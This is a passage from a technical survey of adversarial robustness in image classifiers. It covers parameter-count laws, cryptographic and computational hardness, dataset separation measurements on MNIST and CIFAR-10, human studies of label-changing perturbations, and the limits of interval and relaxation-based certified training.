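These figures assume that CIFAR-10 images vary in 3,072 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant number to be a much smaller effective dimension. If it were 50, about 2.5 million parameters would be enough for a constant of order 1. For MNIST, they take an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and get between 1 and 10 million parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives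 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of 2021 had between 100 million and 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images in the ℓ∞ norm, whereas the law concerns training error and ℓ2 smoothness.

The assumption that labels are noisy matters most for separated classes. The function ‖x‖ − r, which separates points inside a sphere of radius r from those outside, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a single parameter, however many examples there are. This is consistent with the law because these labels contain no noise. Under the law, memorising random labels smoothly takes extra parameters, but a learner need not memorise them. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early prevents such memorisation, and that other researchers had already found it helpful. They suspect that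 similar laws hold without noise, but think a proof would have to take the training process into account.

Later results assume less about the data distribution and are weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a lower bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution, which suggests that a number of parameters proportional to n may sometimes be enough. For CIFAR-10 and 10 million parameters, the bound is 0.07, too small to restrict anything. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports two extensions. Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes the usual classification losses. Wu and colleagues proved a bound of order n^(1/d) for any bounded distribution, which is 1.004 for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. None of these laws rules out robustness for a large enough network, and the sizes they require grow only in proportion to n and d.

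### Some tasks need exponentially large networks

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, showed that a network may need to be far larger to be robust on new inputs than on its training set. If the classes are separated and the radius is small enough, a ReLU network with about nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, can classify all n training inputs correctly under every allowed change. For robust accuracy on the whole distribution, the size may have to grow exponentially with d, even if a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly.

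In their construction, the first d − 1 coordinates of each input give its position on a grid with K positions in each direction. Neighbouring positions are at least 2ε apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and each position gets an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 if the label is +1 and slightly below if it is −1. An ordinary classifier only has to check whether the last coordinate is above 1/2. An adversary can erase that tiny difference, so a robust classifier has to encode the label of every position.

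There are K^(d−1) positions and their labels follow no pattern, so a robust classifier must store every label. With K = 10, that means 100 labels when d = 3 and 10^783 when d = 784. A ReLU network of moderate size can produce only a small fraction of the possible labellings, so for some labelling, every such network misclassifies a constant share of inputs under attack. By the formula of Li and colleagues, the network needs on the order of 10^130 weights when 2ε = 0.1 and d = 784. A similar bound applies to almost any model with a limited number of parameters.

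This also fills a gap in the argument from fragile features. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust feature lacks some of the information that the fragile ones carry, whereas on the grid the robust coordinates contain all of it, but in a form too complicated for any feasible network to use. A network of realistic size must therefore either rely on the simple fragile feature or have poor accuracy, even though the data allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

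Robustness on real images may require a much smaller network. Li and colleagues show that a network with a size exponential in k log d, instead of d, can be robust if the inputs lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface within the d-dimensional space and the adversary has to stay on that surface too. They also prove that, for the worst labelling, the size must still grow exponentially with k. They cite work that compressed MNIST images to nearly 10 dimensions. A grid with 10 positions in each of 10 directions has 10 billion cells, compared with 10^784 for a grid over all 784 pixels.

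Li and colleagues conjecture that limited network size causes the low robust accuracy seen in practice. The theorem gives little support for this, because its hard cases have random labels at every point of the grid, and the labels of cat and dog photographs are presumably not random. If people are as robust as they seem, human vision is evidence that classifying natural images robustly does not require a network of exponential size.

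Other researchers look for the effects of limited size inside trained networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute fragility at least partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to share directions, so activating one also slightly activates others. This interference is usually small, but an adversary can make it add up by activating many features at once.

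They tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When each feature was rarely present, the networks packed in more features per unit and became easier to attack. Adversarial training had the opposite effect on both. The features in ResNet18, a standard image network, can't be counted directly, so Gorton and Lewis instead measured how well a second network could break its activity down into a few separate features at a time. The second network did this better for more robust versions of ResNet18, which fits the theory. They could not vary superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether it causes the fragility there. If it does, a robust network loses accuracy because it has room for fewer features, and a wider network should be able to recover that accuracy.

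### A robust classifier that no fast learner can find

Even with enough data and a large enough network, a learner may be unable to find the right function in a reasonable time. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses cryptography to construct a classification task in which computation time is the only obstacle.

One class consists of random strings of bits. Each string in the other class consists of a short random seed and a longer sequence that a generator computes from it. The generator uses a large number N that is the product of two secret primes. It turns the seed into a square modulo N, repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, and outputs a 1 for each odd result and a 0 for each even one. Anyone who knows the two primes can repeat the calculation and check whether the rest of the string matches the seed. Without the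 primes, no fast program can tell the two classes apart if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds. This is a standard assumption in cryptography that certain questions about squares modulo N are hard to answer without knowing the primes.

The two classes are nevertheless far apart. Suppose the strings have 1,000 bits, of which 500 are the seed. Then 2^500 of the 2^1000 possible strings are generated. Each has at most 2^469 strings within 100 bit changes, so the generated strings and their neighbours make up at most 2^969 strings, or one in two billion. Almost every random string therefore differs from every generated string in more than 100 places. A classifier that answers "generated" if some generated string is within 50 changes is right about nearly every input, and stays right if an adversary flips any 50 bits.

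The bottleneck is computing time. A learner that tries all the possibilities can identify the primes from a number of examples proportional to the length of the key. Under the assumption, every fast learner does hardly better than guessing on some tasks of this kind, even without an adversary. Bubeck and colleagues then add one coordinate that differs by a tiny amount between the labels, which makes ordinary learning trivial. An adversary can erase this difference, so robust learning is as hard as before. They state that a robust classifier is also fast to compute for someone who has the key, although the theorem they cite for this concerns only unaltered strings.

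More data would not help here, and faster computers would help only if they could break the cryptography. The earlier construction by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn needs no secret key. It hides the difference between two classes in a few random directions of a high-dimensional space, and makes both classes resemble the same Gaussian in most simple statistics. A robust classifier exists, and a number of examples proportional to the dimension d is enough to identify it, but any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs exponentially many averages. Many common methods, including the usual ways of training neural networks, learn from such averages.

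Both tasks were designed to be hard. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn say the most important open question is whether anything similar holds for natural distributions, and that even defining a natural distribution of images is difficult. The constructions show that computation can be the sole cause of fragility, but they give no reason to think it is the cause for photographs.

### Training that prefers fragile networks

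Ordinary training may also fail to find a robust network when one exists. Frei and colleagues prove this for a simple case in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). They study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The inputs form clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same label. Gradient flow then leads to networks that classify new inputs well but can be fooled by small ℓ2 changes, even though robust networks of the same type exist. This holds even if the network has many more parameters than there are training examples.

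A simplified version shows where the fragility comes from. Let there be k clusters with exactly perpendicular centres of length √d, half of them positive, and ignore the spread within each cluster. Write s₊ for the sum of the positive centres and s₋ for the sum of the negative ones. One network that satisfies the conditions for an end point of gradient flow, apart from small constant terms, is

f(x) = [max(0, s₊ · x) − max(0, s₋ · x)] / d.

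The network f equals +1 at every positive centre and −1 at every negative one. Subtracting s₊/k from any positive centre and adding s₋/k lowers f from 1 to 0. Each of the k centres contributes only a little to this change, but both hidden units add up all the contributions. The change has length √(d/k), which is 0.1√d with 100 clusters, while the centres are 1.41√d apart.

A robust network has a separate hidden unit for each cluster, which stays off unless the input is close to that cluster's centre μ. The unit for a positive cluster adds max(0, μ · x/d − 1/2) to the output, and the unit for a negative cluster subtracts it. Any change shorter than 0.5√d leaves the correct unit on and all the others off, so this network withstands changes five times as long as the one that makes f misclassify.

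The difference lies in the constant −1/2, which keeps a unit off when it receives only small contributions from other clusters. At the end point of gradient flow, the constant term in each unit follows the same formula as its weights, as if every input had one extra coordinate equal to 1. That coordinate has almost no influence compared with inputs of length √d, so the constant stays far too small to switch a unit off. Adding hidden units, training longer or using more examples from the same clusters does not change this.

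*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) makes a related argument for a broader class of networks. If the altered inputs are harder to fit than the original ones, a network trained only to minimise error on the originals will tend to use simple features rather than the more complex robust ones, so its robust accuracy may be low. More resources of any sort will not necessarily reduce this fragility, but it depends on what the training minimises. Adversarial training minimises something else, so neither result shows that a robustly trained network has to be fragile or inaccurate.

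## Whether the classes in real datasets are separated

If the classes in real images are ε-separated, the data don't force any loss of accuracy, but if they aren't, some of the loss may be permanent. Several groups have measured the distances between real images and found them to be large. It is much less clear what these distances imply about images outside the datasets.

### Distances between the nearest images

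Yang and colleagues took each training and test image in four datasets and used an exact search to find the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. A dataset counts as separated if the smallest of these distances is at least 2ε, where ε is the radius that researchers usually use in attacks on that dataset.

| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Distance needed (2ε) | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image |
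|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The classes in all four datasets are separated at the radii tested. CIFAR-10's classes would still be separated at a radius of 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255, but SVHN's would no longer be separated just above 12/255.

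The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. One SVHN photograph appears twice in the training set, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5. Another pair is nearly identical, and one is plainly mislabelled. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images to get the distance of 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, they removed three photographs that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images.

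Strictly speaking, a single image with two labels breaks separation at every radius. But removing three images from SVHN leaves a separated set, so some classifier is robustly correct on all but three of the training images, a loss of at most 0.004%.

### Counting the errors that close pairs force

The smallest distance shows whether any close pair exists, but not how much accuracy a robust classifier must lose because of close pairs. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) calculated that loss in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. If two images with different labels are at most 2ε apart, a classifier can be robustly correct on at most one of them, because an adversary can turn both into their midpoint.

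Pairing up as many close images with opposite labels as possible, using each image at most once, gives a lower bound on the total number of errors. If this produces M pairs from a dataset of N images, every classifier makes at least M errors under attack, so its robust accuracy on the dataset is at most 1 − M/N.

Each image may be used only once because one unusual image can be close to many others. If a single 7 lies within 2ε of three different 3s, there are three close pairs, but a classifier can get the 7 wrong and all the 3s right. The largest matching contains one pair, which is the correct number of forced errors. For two classes, the König–Egerváry theorem on matchings guarantees that the bound is exact, meaning that some classifier makes exactly M errors.

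For whole distributions, the matching becomes a transport problem, which is to move the probability of one class onto the other so that as little of it as possible moves farther than 2ε. If C is the smallest fraction that must move farther than 2ε and the classes are equally common, the best possible robust accuracy is (1 + C)/2. For the two Gaussian classes described at the start, C is 0.866, which gives the same 93.3% as before. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends this approach with bounds that use the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

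Bhagoji and colleagues computed the matching for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). In the ℓ∞ norm, the resulting lower bound on any classifier's error was zero for CIFAR-10 up to a radius of about 0.2, six times the usual radius. For the other two datasets, the bound stayed at or near zero until the radius approached 0.5. At that radius an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

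In the ℓ2 norm the bounds are more informative, and adversarially trained networks made more errors than the bounds require. The gap grew with the radius and was widest on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped working at a radius of about 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, even though making the classes indistinguishable takes a much larger ℓ2 change on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The distance between classes therefore can't explain the failure.

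### From the sample to the distribution

These results cover only the images in particular datasets. A classifier also has to work on new images, and the existence theorem for separated classes is about every image that could occur.

A matching computed on a sample underestimates, on average, the forced error rate on the whole distribution. This is because the classifier with the best robust accuracy on the distribution has the same average error on random samples as on the distribution, but the best classifier for any one sample does at least as well on that sample. A large number of forced errors in a sample would therefore be good evidence of a conflict in the data, but a zero may mean only that the sample is small.

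Yang and colleagues did not try their test on a distribution whose classes are known to overlap. The Tsipras distribution, which has one strong feature and d weak ones, is such a distribution, and the test's outcome on it is easy to calculate. Let d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and let the strong feature match the label 95% of the time. If η = 3/√d (about 0.054) and ε = 2η (about 0.11), the trade-off theorem applies.

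Now draw 50,000 points, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, with half of them in each class:

1. There are 25,000 × 25,000 = 625 million pairs with opposite labels.
2. In each weak feature, the two points of a pair differ by a Gaussian amount with mean 2η = 0.108 and variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41.
3. A pair lies within ℓ∞ distance t only if all 3,072 differences are at most t in size. The strong feature differs by at most 2, so it doesn't matter when t is larger than that.
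4. If q is the probability that one difference exceeds t, the expected number of pairs within t is 625 million × (1 − q)^3072. This equals 1 when q is about 0.66%.
5. A Gaussian variable with this mean and variance exceeds t in size 0.66% of the time when t is about 3.85.

The closest pair should therefore be about 3.8 apart, nearly 18 times the required distance of 2ε = 0.22. The chance that any pair is closer than 3.5 is less than one in a billion. By this test, the Tsipras sample looks much better separated than CIFAR-10, where the closest pair is only 3.4 times the required distance apart.

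The matching bound fails in the same way. It shows no forced errors in the sample, but every classifier has a robust error of at least 5% on the distribution, because the adversary can make the weak features useless and the strong one is wrong 5% of the time. A sample would need about 10^1,400 examples to have a reasonable chance of containing even one pair within 2ε.

The cause is the large number of dimensions. Two points are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm if they differ greatly in just one coordinate, and with 3,072 noisy coordinates, at least one almost always differs that much. The classes do overlap, but no sample of feasible size contains points from different classes close enough together to show it.

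Yang and colleagues assigned labels to real images at random and measured the distances again. Their experiment has the same implication for real images, though they used it to make a different point.

| Dataset | Distance needed (2ε) | Closest training pair, true labels | Closest training pair, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
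| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

They concluded that images from different classes are further apart than images in general, and the smallest distances support this. But CIFAR-10 and MNIST pass the test even with random labels. The smallest distance between a CIFAR-10 test image and a differently labelled training image was then 0.098, which also passes. No classifier can predict random labels for new images better than by guessing, with or without an adversary. So a dataset can pass the test at the usual radius even if its classes overlap completely.

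The average distances differ even less. A CIFAR-10 training image is on average 0.479 from the nearest image of another class with the true labels, and 0.476 with random labels. The difference is larger on MNIST, where the averages are 0.990 and 0.902. The zero for Restricted ImageNet comes from duplicate photographs.

Yang and colleagues write that their theorem is about all possible inputs, while their measurements are of actual data, so the results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They add that if close images from different classes do exist, such images are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should still be possible.

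In one sense that is right, since the existence theorem guarantees a suitable classifier for any separated test set. To show that ordinary networks can represent such classifiers, Yang and colleagues trained some on data that included the test images. On CIFAR-10 the network reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack. The results for MNIST and SVHN were nearly as good. This shows that networks of a standard design are large enough to be accurate and robust on tens of thousands of photographs at once.

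It doesn't show that anyone could find such a classifier without seeing the test labels. A perfect classifier also exists for any test set drawn from the Tsipras distribution, because the points in the test set are so far apart. But a learner that has to choose a classifier before seeing the test set can't expect more than 95% robust accuracy, however much training data it has.

The calculation doesn't show that the CIFAR-10 classes overlap, either. The weak features in the Tsipras distribution vary independently, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. Images therefore vary in far fewer independent ways, so close pairs would turn up in smaller samples. One would expect much the same measurements whether or not the classes were separated.

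If networks label nearly every test photograph correctly, the same photograph must rarely occur with two labels. But classes can come within 2ε of each other without sharing any images, so high standard accuracy doesn't show that they are separated. The classes in the Tsipras distribution aren't separated, for example, yet its best classifier has 99.95% standard accuracy.

### An estimate that the classes overlap

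Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius. If they are right, the data severely limit certified accuracy even against tiny perturbations.

Their argument starts from the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve on unaltered inputs. It is above zero whenever the same input can occur with different labels. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but might show a dog from behind. They reply to Yang and colleagues that some uncertainty is inevitable because taking or compressing a photograph always loses information. They also cite a project in which people labeled the same CIFAR-10 images differently.

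They calculate the cap in three steps:

1. They estimate each class's probability density from its images. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small bump of probability around every image and adds up the bumps.
2. They spread each density out over the perturbation radius, as if every image had received a random change of up to ε. This makes the classes overlap more, or at least no less. On Moons, an artificial dataset with two features, it raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% at ε = 0.15.
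3. They count as lost every spread-out input within ε of a place where the best classifier's answer changes. To this they add the errors that the best classifier makes elsewhere.

The remaining share is the cap. It is consistent with the results the paper reports for CIFAR-10, where the best certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. A network trained for the paper reached 60.12%. On Moons, the cap was 85.72%, and the paper's own network came within 1.5 percentage points of it.

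The first reason to doubt the figure for CIFAR-10 is that it depends on the width of the bumps. With two features, a few thousand points cover the space well and the width has little effect on the estimate. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions, so almost all of the estimated density lies where there are no images. The closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart. If no bump extended more than 0.09 from its image in any pixel value, the formula would give a cap of 100%. The lower cap therefore comes from using wider bumps, which means assuming that each class extends well beyond its known images and into the neighbourhood of other classes.

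The second problem is that the formula counts the perturbation twice. Step 2 moves each input by up to ε, and step 3 then requires the moved input to be a further ε from the boundary. Suppose each class is a single point on a line, and the two points are 2.5ε apart. A boundary halfway between them is 1.25ε from each, so it gives 100% robust accuracy at radius ε. After step 2, the first class is spread evenly from −ε to ε and the second from 1.5ε to 3.5ε. Step 3 discards everything between 0.5ε and 2ε, which contains a quarter of each class. The formula therefore caps robust accuracy at 75% when 100% is achievable, so the 67.49% isn't a valid upper limit even if the density estimate is right.

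Zhang and Sun also derive a lower cap from a stricter definition, under which a classifier can't be robust at an input if the label of that input or any of its neighbours is uncertain. Under this definition, a classifier that predicts the label from a single feature, which equals +1 or −1 and is right 95% of the time, has a robust accuracy of zero, even though the adversary can't change any of its predictions. Their network's score on Moons fell from 84.24% to almost zero. This cap has little bearing on robust accuracy as most researchers measure it.

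Results at a larger radius also cast doubt on the 67.49% figure. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached 73.71% empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. If the network is truly robust on 73.71% of images at 8/255, it is robust on at least as many at 2/255.

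The AutoAttack result doesn't strictly refute the cap, because attacks only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. For the cap to hold, at least 622 of the 7,371 test images that survived AutoAttack would have to be vulnerable to a change a quarter as large as those it was allowed to make, and its four strong attacks would have to have missed them all. A certificate that covered more than 67.49% of the test images at 2/255 would refute the cap. An ℓ2 certificate that covered the same share at a radius of at least 0.435 would also refute it, since no ℓ∞ change of 2/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has a larger ℓ2 norm than that.

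### Changes that alter the true label

Separation is a property of naturally occurring images. Robust accuracy also depends on altered images, and it is a sensible measure only if the alterations don't change the true label, which Mangal and colleagues assume.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For a given digit, their program searched the images of other digits for the closest one, allowing small rotations and shifts, then altered the original toward that image as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand for each type of attack, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people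 who saw it agreed on a new label.

| ℓ∞ radius | Label changed, automatic alterations | Label changed, alterations by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People rarely disagreed about the unaltered digits. All of them gave the same label to 98 out of 100.

By the nearest-pair test, MNIST is separated at 0.3, a radius common in research on the dataset, because its closest differently labelled images are 0.737 apart. But at least a fifth of the digits have an image within 0.3 that people read as a different digit. Such images don't appear in MNIST, which consists of centred, straightened digits in nearly pure black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large version of MNIST might not contain them. MNIST's classes may therefore be separated even though the classes that people recognise are not.

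This can make a correct certificate misleading. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On their 100 automatic alterations at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as its certificate would suggest. But its label matched the one people gave the altered image only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time when the alterations were made by hand. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the label would stay the same even when an alteration changed the digit, for example from a 3 to a 5.

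More robust networks did worse on this test. Among the automatic alterations at 0.3 that changed the label people gave, an ordinary network's answer matched the new label in 33% of cases, and that of a network adversarially trained at that radius matched in none. Tramèr and colleagues explain how such a network can still score well on the test set. MNIST contains features, such as the number of bright pixels, that predict the label and resist large changes but have little to do with what makes a digit an 8. A network can use these features to be robust at radii where it should change its answer. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks match people's labels more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

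No choice of radius removes the problem. In one ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19, and random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier that is robust to every change of that size will still label the pineapple a goldfinch, while one with a smaller radius may change its label in response to some larger but meaningless change. A distance that always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels would solve this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example.

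For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people. The training images pass the nearest-pair test at that radius too. At the usual radius of 8/255, the effect on people is smaller but still measurable.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their best network were still valid. Three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 labelled each image, and the three people said how confident they were. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. Of these, 39% seemed to show an object of the wrong class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The others showed nothing recognisable.

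If the judgements are right, a classifier that answered as people do on all of these images would have a robust accuracy of at most about 92.7%, because it would be marked wrong on the 727 invalid ones. Bartoldson and colleagues give a similar figure for people, 90.46%, which assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 altered images that didn't fool the network. They also predict that the robust accuracy achieved by adversarial training would stop improving at about 90%, close to their figure for people, even with unlimited data and computing power.

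The study was small, and all three participants knew the research. Judging by their scores, they also misread more than a tenth of the same images before any alteration. Some of the 727 may therefore have been unreadable from the start, since a few photographs are hard for anyone to recognize at 32 × 32 pixels.

Even taken at face value, invalid images account for only 7.3 points of the network's 26.3% error rate on the test set under attack. In the other 1,902 misclassified images, almost three quarters of the errors, people could still identify the original object by the study's rule. With the invalid images removed, the network's empirical robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

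Label-changing alterations also can't explain why robust networks do worse on ordinary photographs, because the most accurate classifier has to differ from the most robust one only if naturally occurring inputs from different classes lie close together. If an altered picture of a horse looks like a dog but no such picture occurs naturally, a classifier can keep calling it a horse without losing any standard accuracy. People will disagree with that label, but it reduces ordinary accuracy only if the classifier is used where such pictures do occur.

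## Whether interval, relaxation and Lipschitz certificates cost accuracy

Training a network so that its robustness can be proved usually lowers its accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured this cost on CIFAR-10 with pairs of networks of the same seven-layer design. They trained one network of each pair adversarially and the other with their own certified method, AD-CERT. These are the results for ℓ∞ changes:

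| Radius ε | Training | Standard accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The zeros are estimates, because the verifier could not reach a result for any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. It missed few robust images on the AD-CERT networks, since certified accuracy is 3.3 points below empirical robust accuracy at 2/255 and 0.9 points below at 8/255. The main loss is in standard accuracy, which is 9.5 points lower at 2/255 and 19.9 points lower at 8/255. Melis and colleagues also report an adversarially trained network of this design with 79.0% standard accuracy at 8/255, and the loss relative to that network is 25 points.

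Such a loss of accuracy could occur because the certifier is too loose, because the architecture cannot represent a function that the certifier can verify, or because the optimiser fails to find that function.

### Interval bounds and convex relaxations

Interval bound propagation computes a lowest and highest possible value for every unit, layer by layer. A network with two neurons is enough to make these bounds too wide. Let the score be

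s(x) = 1.75 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1),

and let the classifier answer A if the score is positive. The input is x = 1, and the adversary may move it by up to 1, to anywhere between 0 and 2. Over that range the score falls from 1.75 to 0.75 and never reaches zero, so the classifier is robust at this input. The interval calculation goes as follows:

1. Since x is between 0 and 2, the first neuron's output is between 0 and 2.
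2. Since x − 1 is between −1 and 1, the second neuron's output is between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest possible score is therefore 1.75 − 2 + 0 = −0.25, and the highest is 1.75 − 0 + 1 = 2.75.

The lower bound is negative, so there is no certificate. The bound combines the first neuron's output at x = 2 with the second neuron's output at x = 0, although x can't have both values at once.

A convex relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. If a neuron's input has the same sign over the whole range, its ReLU is simply a straight line and needs no approximation. A neuron whose input can take either sign is called unstable. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, a relaxation called DeepZ uses two parallel lines:

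λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ λ(z − l), where λ = u/(u − l).

In the example, the first neuron's output is just x. The second neuron is unstable with l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 1/2 and its output is at least (x − 1)/2. The score is then at least 1.75 − x + (x − 1)/2 = 1.25 − x/2, which is never below 0.25, so the tighter certifier proves that the score stays positive, which the intervals could not.

Rewriting the network works too. The formula 0.75 + max(0, 1 − max(0, x)) gives the same score as the original network for every x and also uses two neurons, but its interval bounds are exactly 0.75 and 1.75. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, use a similar pair of networks to illustrate that certifiability depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself.

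### Whether a network suited to intervals exists

Baader and colleagues proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any δ > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs in that region.

Their construction cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from "bumps", small networks that output 1 on a chosen box and fall to 0 just outside it. A bump's interval bounds stay between 0 and 1, and a clipping step keeps each slice in that range too. For any box of inputs, at most four slices add error, each by no more than its own height, so thinner slices give tighter bounds.

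So for every accurate and robust network, there is another that is about as accurate and that interval analysis can certify about as well as a complete verifier could certify the first. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find such a network, either the network being trained was too small or the optimiser was unsuccessful.

They leave open how large the network must be. With a grid of 10 steps per pixel, each pixel has 66 possible ranges, so a 784-pixel image allows 66^784 boxes, a number with more than 1,400 digits. The construction may need a bump for many of these boxes. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to other activation functions and proves that no efficient general construction exists.

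In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, the same three researchers later published what seems to be the opposite result (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021). They considered three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one labelled positive and the others negative. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1. They proved that no ReLU network of any size or shape lets interval bounds prove robustness at all those radii.

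Suppose interval bounds could prove some network robust at every radius below 1. Its score would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, the interval bounds for some range strictly between them include that value. The bounds for some range inside (−1, 1) would therefore include zero, and the proof would fail at a radius below 1.

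The two theorems are compatible because Baader and colleagues' theorem lets the network depend on the radius, while the other rules out a single network that works for every radius up to 1. For a radius of 0.99, the function 1 − |x| is at least 0.01 on the range from −0.99 to 0.99, so with δ below 0.01, Baader and colleagues' theorem gives a network whose interval bounds are positive on that range. By the same argument, the bounds are negative around the other two points.

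Mirman and colleagues say their result helps to explain the gap between certified and standard accuracy. That seems unlikely for the three-point theorem, which takes away only an arbitrarily small part of the radius that could be certified. The classes in CIFAR-10's training set stay separated up to a radius of about 27/255, and the usual radius of 8/255 is well below the one at which the theorem applies.

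Their second theorem is more restrictive, but it applies to networks with one hidden layer. If points lie 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, interval bounds at radius α cannot certify any such network on 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up). For α = 0.1, certification fails at 25 or more points, although a robust network with one hidden layer exists for any number of points.

Interval bounds can fail on a shallow network because a neuron that bends the function at one point usually stays active at all later points. For a zigzag between +1 and −1, each bend needs a neuron whose output changes by 0.2 when x moves by 0.1. These changes mostly cancel, so the true score moves by only 0.1. Interval bounds add them up instead, and five active neurons are enough to make the bounds reach zero. Deeper networks can avoid this, so the second limit applies to shallow networks certified with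 interval bounds. For deep networks at a radius below the maximum, the remaining limits are the size of the network needed and the optimiser's ability to find it.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Certified training minimises the ordinary loss on worst-case scores, using the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) found that tighter relaxations usually hurt, even though they overstate the worst case less.

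They compared intervals with four tighter relaxations. DeepZ is the relaxation used in the example above. CROWN has the same upper line but uses either 0 or z as the lower line, whichever fits better. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the final bound. hBox uses intervals only for unstable neurons. They measured tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, so a larger area means a tighter relaxation.

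| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
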